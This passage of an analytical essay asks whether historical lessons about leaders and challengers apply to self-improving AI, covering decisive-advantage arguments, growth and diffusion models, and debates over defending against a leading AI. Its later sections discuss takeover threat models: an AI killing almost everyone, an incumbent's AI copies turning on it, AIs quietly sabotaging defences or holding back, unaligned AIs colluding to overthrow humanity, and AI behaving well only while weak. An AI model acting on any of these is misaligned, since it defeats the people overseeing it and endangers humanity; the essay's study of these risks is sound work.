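Copying has the best support from both cases and counts. Arreguín-Toft's strong sides won far more often when they used the same kind of strategy as their opponents, and the drive makers that never copied all disappeared. Stakes have some support, because foreign occupiers did worse against insurgents than home governments did. (Occupiers also know less about the country, so stakes may not be the whole reason.)

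The evidence that size helped leads last is qualified. Richer states won more of Europe's battles after 1650, and income per head predicted the winners of twentieth-century battles, but total size predicted the winners of wars little better than chance. The evidence for a willingness to make one's own assets obsolete comes from one well-measured industry and a few warships. The statistical evidence for unity weakens once researchers account for income, leaving stories such as Tlaxcala's as support.

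The evidence for secrecy, the absence of force, and time and depth to recover comes only from the cases. The evidence for time comes from just a handful of campaigns, although time looks like the most important condition in the table. In most of those campaigns, an ocean, a channel or a vast territory provided the protection.

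## Whether the record applies to self-improving AI

Until a few years ago, people did all the inventing, and they needed years to turn an invention into a fleet, an army or an industry. That delay gave many incumbents time to respond. AI could shorten the delay, because AI systems can help people build better AI systems and may one day do so alone. If each generation produced the next faster, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid growth in AI ability. A leader might then pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up, or might have only weeks to respond to a challenger with a better method.

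### Hoarded ideas

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), written a year before his work on Cortés and Pizarro, Kokotajlo argued that a single AI project could become able to take over the world even if progress were gradual and spread over many companies. He started from Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

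1. On several occasions in the last 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could have conquered them. Kokotajlo imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910.
2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years should have the same effect.
3. The leading project can build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everything that others publish.

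People often object that no project could out-invent the rest of the world. Kokotajlo replied that it wouldn't have to, because its rivals don't share their secrets with one another either. He thought its inventions would mostly stay secret, since leaks and spying depend on people and wouldn't speed up as much as research. Investors had also funded loss-making AI laboratories for years, so a project could survive for a while without selling its inventions. He knew that Britain had failed to keep its machines at home, but he considered a whole economy much leakier than one company.

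In his scenario, leaks and sales cut a one-year lead to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the industrial revolution. His own multiplier gives 5 to 50 years, so six months would reach his 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times faster than during the industrial revolution. The 30-year mark is also doubtful, because American forces were probably about a generation ahead of the Taliban in most weapons and still left Afghanistan to them.

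Christiano doubted that a company could do this. A firm that refuses to sell its inventions gives up income that would buy more computing power, so rivals that sell and reinvest should overtake it. He found it more plausible for a country. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) quotes him as agreeing that a major power might pull far enough ahead to "win a war handily", and might do so in less and less time as progress sped up.

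In the same review, written in 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival finds 10 a year, the lead is three years. If the rival speeds up to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months, and a three-year lead requires 300.

Even if every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader's advantage in time would only hold steady. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which both projects can use, the gap in time shrinks sharply. American and Chinese AI developers have so far resembled the two cars, since the lag in months has stayed roughly constant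 while the gap in ability has widened.

Kokotajlo still thinks that having 30% of the important research inside one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. He also points out that a company could control a government without defeating it, perhaps through lobbying and deception, much as Pizarro issued orders through Atahualpa.

### Growth that speeds up with size

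Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay that uses Britain as a precedent for a very large jump, starts from the size of economies. After AGI, he argues, a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would do more work and produce more output. Its growth rate would then rise with its size. In the simplest version the growth rate equals k × Y, where Y is output and k is a constant. Output after t years is then

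Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the output at the start. Suppose k is 0.1 and two economies start at 1 and 0.5.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |

The larger economy's growth rate rises from 10% a year to 100% by year 9, while the smaller one's rises from 5% to 9%. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 10, so it must break down before then. It is the urn model with a feedback strength of 2. With Christiano's split of 99 to 1, the smaller side grows by about 1% in the time the larger side grows tenfold.

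Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, and he considers several objections to his argument, including one about trade. Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so if the United States, with about 25% of world output, tried to grow on its own, the other 75% could outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of pulling ahead of the rest. He thinks the United States could pass half by repeating Britain's eightfold rise, but a threefold rise would bring it only to about half. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

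Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader, since no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company. Davidson thinks a leader might accept the damage. If every country's output temporarily fell to a third of its previous level, the leader's share would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would soon recover.

Davidson finds the objection from diffusion much stronger. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, for example to German manufacturers, who own factories and employ skilled workers. The Germans would then build the new robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid profitable sales to friendly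 countries. Davidson thinks a bloc would most likely pull away through an alliance that extends today's chip controls against authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AIs might also pull away.

Diffusion also undermines the 99 to 1 calculation, because an unaligned AI that can buy, copy or steal the larger side's technology doesn't have to rely on its own 1% alone to grow.

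A leader with a temporary advantage might make it permanent by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90% of world output when spaceflight became cheap could claim 90% of the solar system's energy, and keep that share after others had caught up in technology. No incumbent since the conquest of the Americas has had so much unclaimed or weakly defended wealth within reach, so there is little historical evidence about how such an expansion would go.

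Davidson also considers a single company that acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots nine months before a rival matches its AI. The company would have to double its holdings every month to own more by then than the $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Davidson would bet against this right after AGI, when he expects a doubling to take about a year, but thinks it more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software.

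### Two blocs and three gaps

Davidson's formula has no place for diffusion. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, puts diffusion and feedback into one model. It follows two blocs, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them, in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. Leaving out the initial head start and the limits set by hardware, the core of the model is a pair of linked gap equations:

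rate of change of the technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

rate of change of the deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap

As in the single gap equation, a negative λ means that a gap closes by itself. The coefficient β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it widely, and ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. Even if both gaps tend to close by themselves, the lead will grow if

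βρ > λxλz

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the lead shrinks and eventually halves about every seven years. If they are both 0.3, it eventually doubles about every seven years. The lead can grow this way without an intelligence explosion in either bloc. When a chip shortage limits deployment, a similar loop can arise because the richer bloc buys more chips, uses more AI, learns more and becomes richer still.

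Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with randomly chosen coefficients and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The two blocs converged in 20 to 24% of the runs, depending on the head start and on how quickly investment responded. In 39 to 62%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In the rest, the lead was growing but still small, and the leader was about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

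The 100-fold result depends almost entirely on the assumed range of λx, which is positive when a lead in technology widens by itself. λx was positive in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive value. Roughly 78% of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. If only a tenth of the values had been positive, about 13% of all runs would have reached it.

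The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. It assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. For the lower limit, Sytsma could draw on studies of how quickly research loses its value. The percentages therefore show what follows from a range of assumptions, not how likely a permanent lead is.

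Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest package, which restricted the leader's chips, investment and learning, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology but in only 12% of those with it. Acting earlier worked better in both cases. The model assumes that each bloc's AI does what its operators want, so it doesn't cover cases where a leader loses control of its AI.

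### How much AI speeds up AI research

λx is positive only if better AI helps its owner build the next AI faster than rivals can build theirs. The evidence on how much AI helps researchers has changed quickly. In early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a later study, some of the same people were 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited programmers were 4% faster. Both later results could be due to chance, and METR regards them as very weak evidence of the size of the effect because the experiment probably missed people and tasks that benefit most.

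A survey published in May by METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. The typical answer was that AI had multiplied the value by 1.4 to 2 and made them three times as fast. When the question was worded the same way for each date, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. People tend to judge their own speed poorly, and METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains are this large.

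Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, argues that Anthropic's researchers are therefore more than twice as productive overall, even though coding is only part of their job. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the estimate.

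Sceptics can point to a more direct test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. So far, 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, by METR's estimate, and spent most of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the record-holding program from March 2026 and budgets of up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. However, the program was already highly optimised, which made further gains difficult, and AI has improved since.

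Experts were divided before most of these results came out. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who saw a path to fully automated AI research and others who saw an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

A general speedup in research doesn't lengthen a lead, because followers use AI tools too. If the leader works at twice its old speed and its rival at 1.8 times, only the small difference between those speedups widens the gap. The leader gains more when it keeps its best models for its own staff.

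### Copying and stealing software

Britain and Germany needed at least three years to copy a new warship, and each copy cost nearly as much as the original. An AI developer that works out a rival's method can add it to every copy of its own model at almost no expense. This favours an incumbent with most of the world's chips, because it can run far more copies than the challenger. It also lets the aligned side match a rival's advance more easily than any navy could, if it sees the method in time.

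Theft has changed even more. Even with Klaus Fuchs's help, Soviet workers had to build the reactors and make the plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. Unwritten skills protected Lancashire's cotton mills for decades, but they would give an AI developer little protection against a thief, because the weights contain much of the skill that went into the model. If the incumbent's model is aligned, a thief could retrain it to pursue other goals.

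A thief with 1% of the chips would have AI as good as the incumbent's but only about a hundredth as many copies. This is roughly the situation in Christiano's argument, so after a theft, the hopeful case depends entirely on whether the number of copies matters.

### Fast machines and slow institutions

In 1909 Britain spent months arguing over funding for new dreadnoughts and still won the race, because Germany needed years to build its own. An AI that did a year's research in a month would leave much less time for argument. Parliaments, courts and armies would still work at human speed, and Sytsma's simulations suggest that late action is often futile when technology reinforces itself. The incumbent could let its own AI respond at machine speed, but people would then have to approve in advance what it may do or let it decide for itself.

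A challenger that needed factories, power stations or weapons would give the incumbent some warning, because these still take time to build, but one that attacked through software or persuasion might give none.

### The second-best AI as a defender

The scenario *AI 2027* has two endings, and in the worse one the leading AI kills almost everyone. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that other AIs could prevent this. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. He applies the same reasoning to manipulation, since people could have a slightly less brilliant AI check what a brilliant persuader told them.

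His defence depends on three conditions. Local authorities must control police and other physical security, so that the leading AI doesn't command all of it. That AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. It also must not control so much of what people read that nobody prepares.

Kokotajlo replied in comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that the second-best AI would probably be too far behind. He fears that defenders with a six-month lag would lose, because the stronger AI would think of an attack they hadn't foreseen or would sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI safe would set a company back by more than that. Davidson answered in the same discussion that a six-month lag seems acceptable, since building physical infrastructure and taking over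 the world would both take years.

Each has some historical support. The Royal Navy was briefly behind France in ironclads but came to no harm, because France didn't attack. In 1940, France had plenty of weapons but lost within weeks to a plan it hadn't foreseen.

Buterin argues that an imperfect defence can be enough, because a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position from attacking. This resembles the nuclear stalemate of the 1950s, when the prospect of a few bombs surviving an attack was enough to make a stronger side cautious. Buterin's argument applies better to an incumbent AI than to a late challenger, which would have much less to lose. Past challengers usually wanted to rule the people they fought, or at least had to live on the same planet afterwards. An AI that needed neither people nor clean air could use weapons that no conqueror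 would have wanted to use.

### An incumbent's own AI

Defeated rulers often had disloyal subjects, but their engineers and soldiers rarely turned on them all at once. If the incumbent's researchers, programmers and security staff are mostly copies of one AI, a single hidden flaw could turn them all against the incumbent. The AI would then control the incumbent's lead in resources. The outcome might resemble the collapse of the Afghan army, whose hundreds of thousands of men on the payroll proved to be of little use.

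Kokotajlo thinks this is the main weakness in Buterin's argument. In the scenario's worse ending, the leading company wrongly believes that its AI is loyal. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, added that the AIs would design the defences and could quietly produce bad ones. Davidson was more hopeful and suggested that employees could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defences and compare its list with one from human experts. If the AI missed a great idea, that would be evidence against it, and the company could train it to stop holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that staff would ever agree on what the evidence meant.

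Competition between companies may not help if they all fail to control their AI systems. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought that several unaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. In Mexico the smaller side won partly because the majority was divided, but with AI the majority could consist of systems that their owners had never really controlled.

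### Learning from defeat

Many incumbents kept their lead only because they could recover from a defeat. The Soviet Union lost whole armies to encirclement in 1941 and encircled German forces the following year. The British army escaped from France and came back in 1944. An unaligned AI that took over the world would leave nobody able to recover, so the Incas, who never regained their empire after the Spanish conquest, are a closer comparison than the Royal Navy.

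Developers can learn first from weaker systems, whose failures people can survive and study. But an AI may behave well only because it is too weak to win a conflict, and its good behaviour is then little evidence of how a stronger successor would behave. People also don't always act on warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, asked in the same discussion why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before such delusions appeared. He added that even after Covid-19, governments hadn't shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous.
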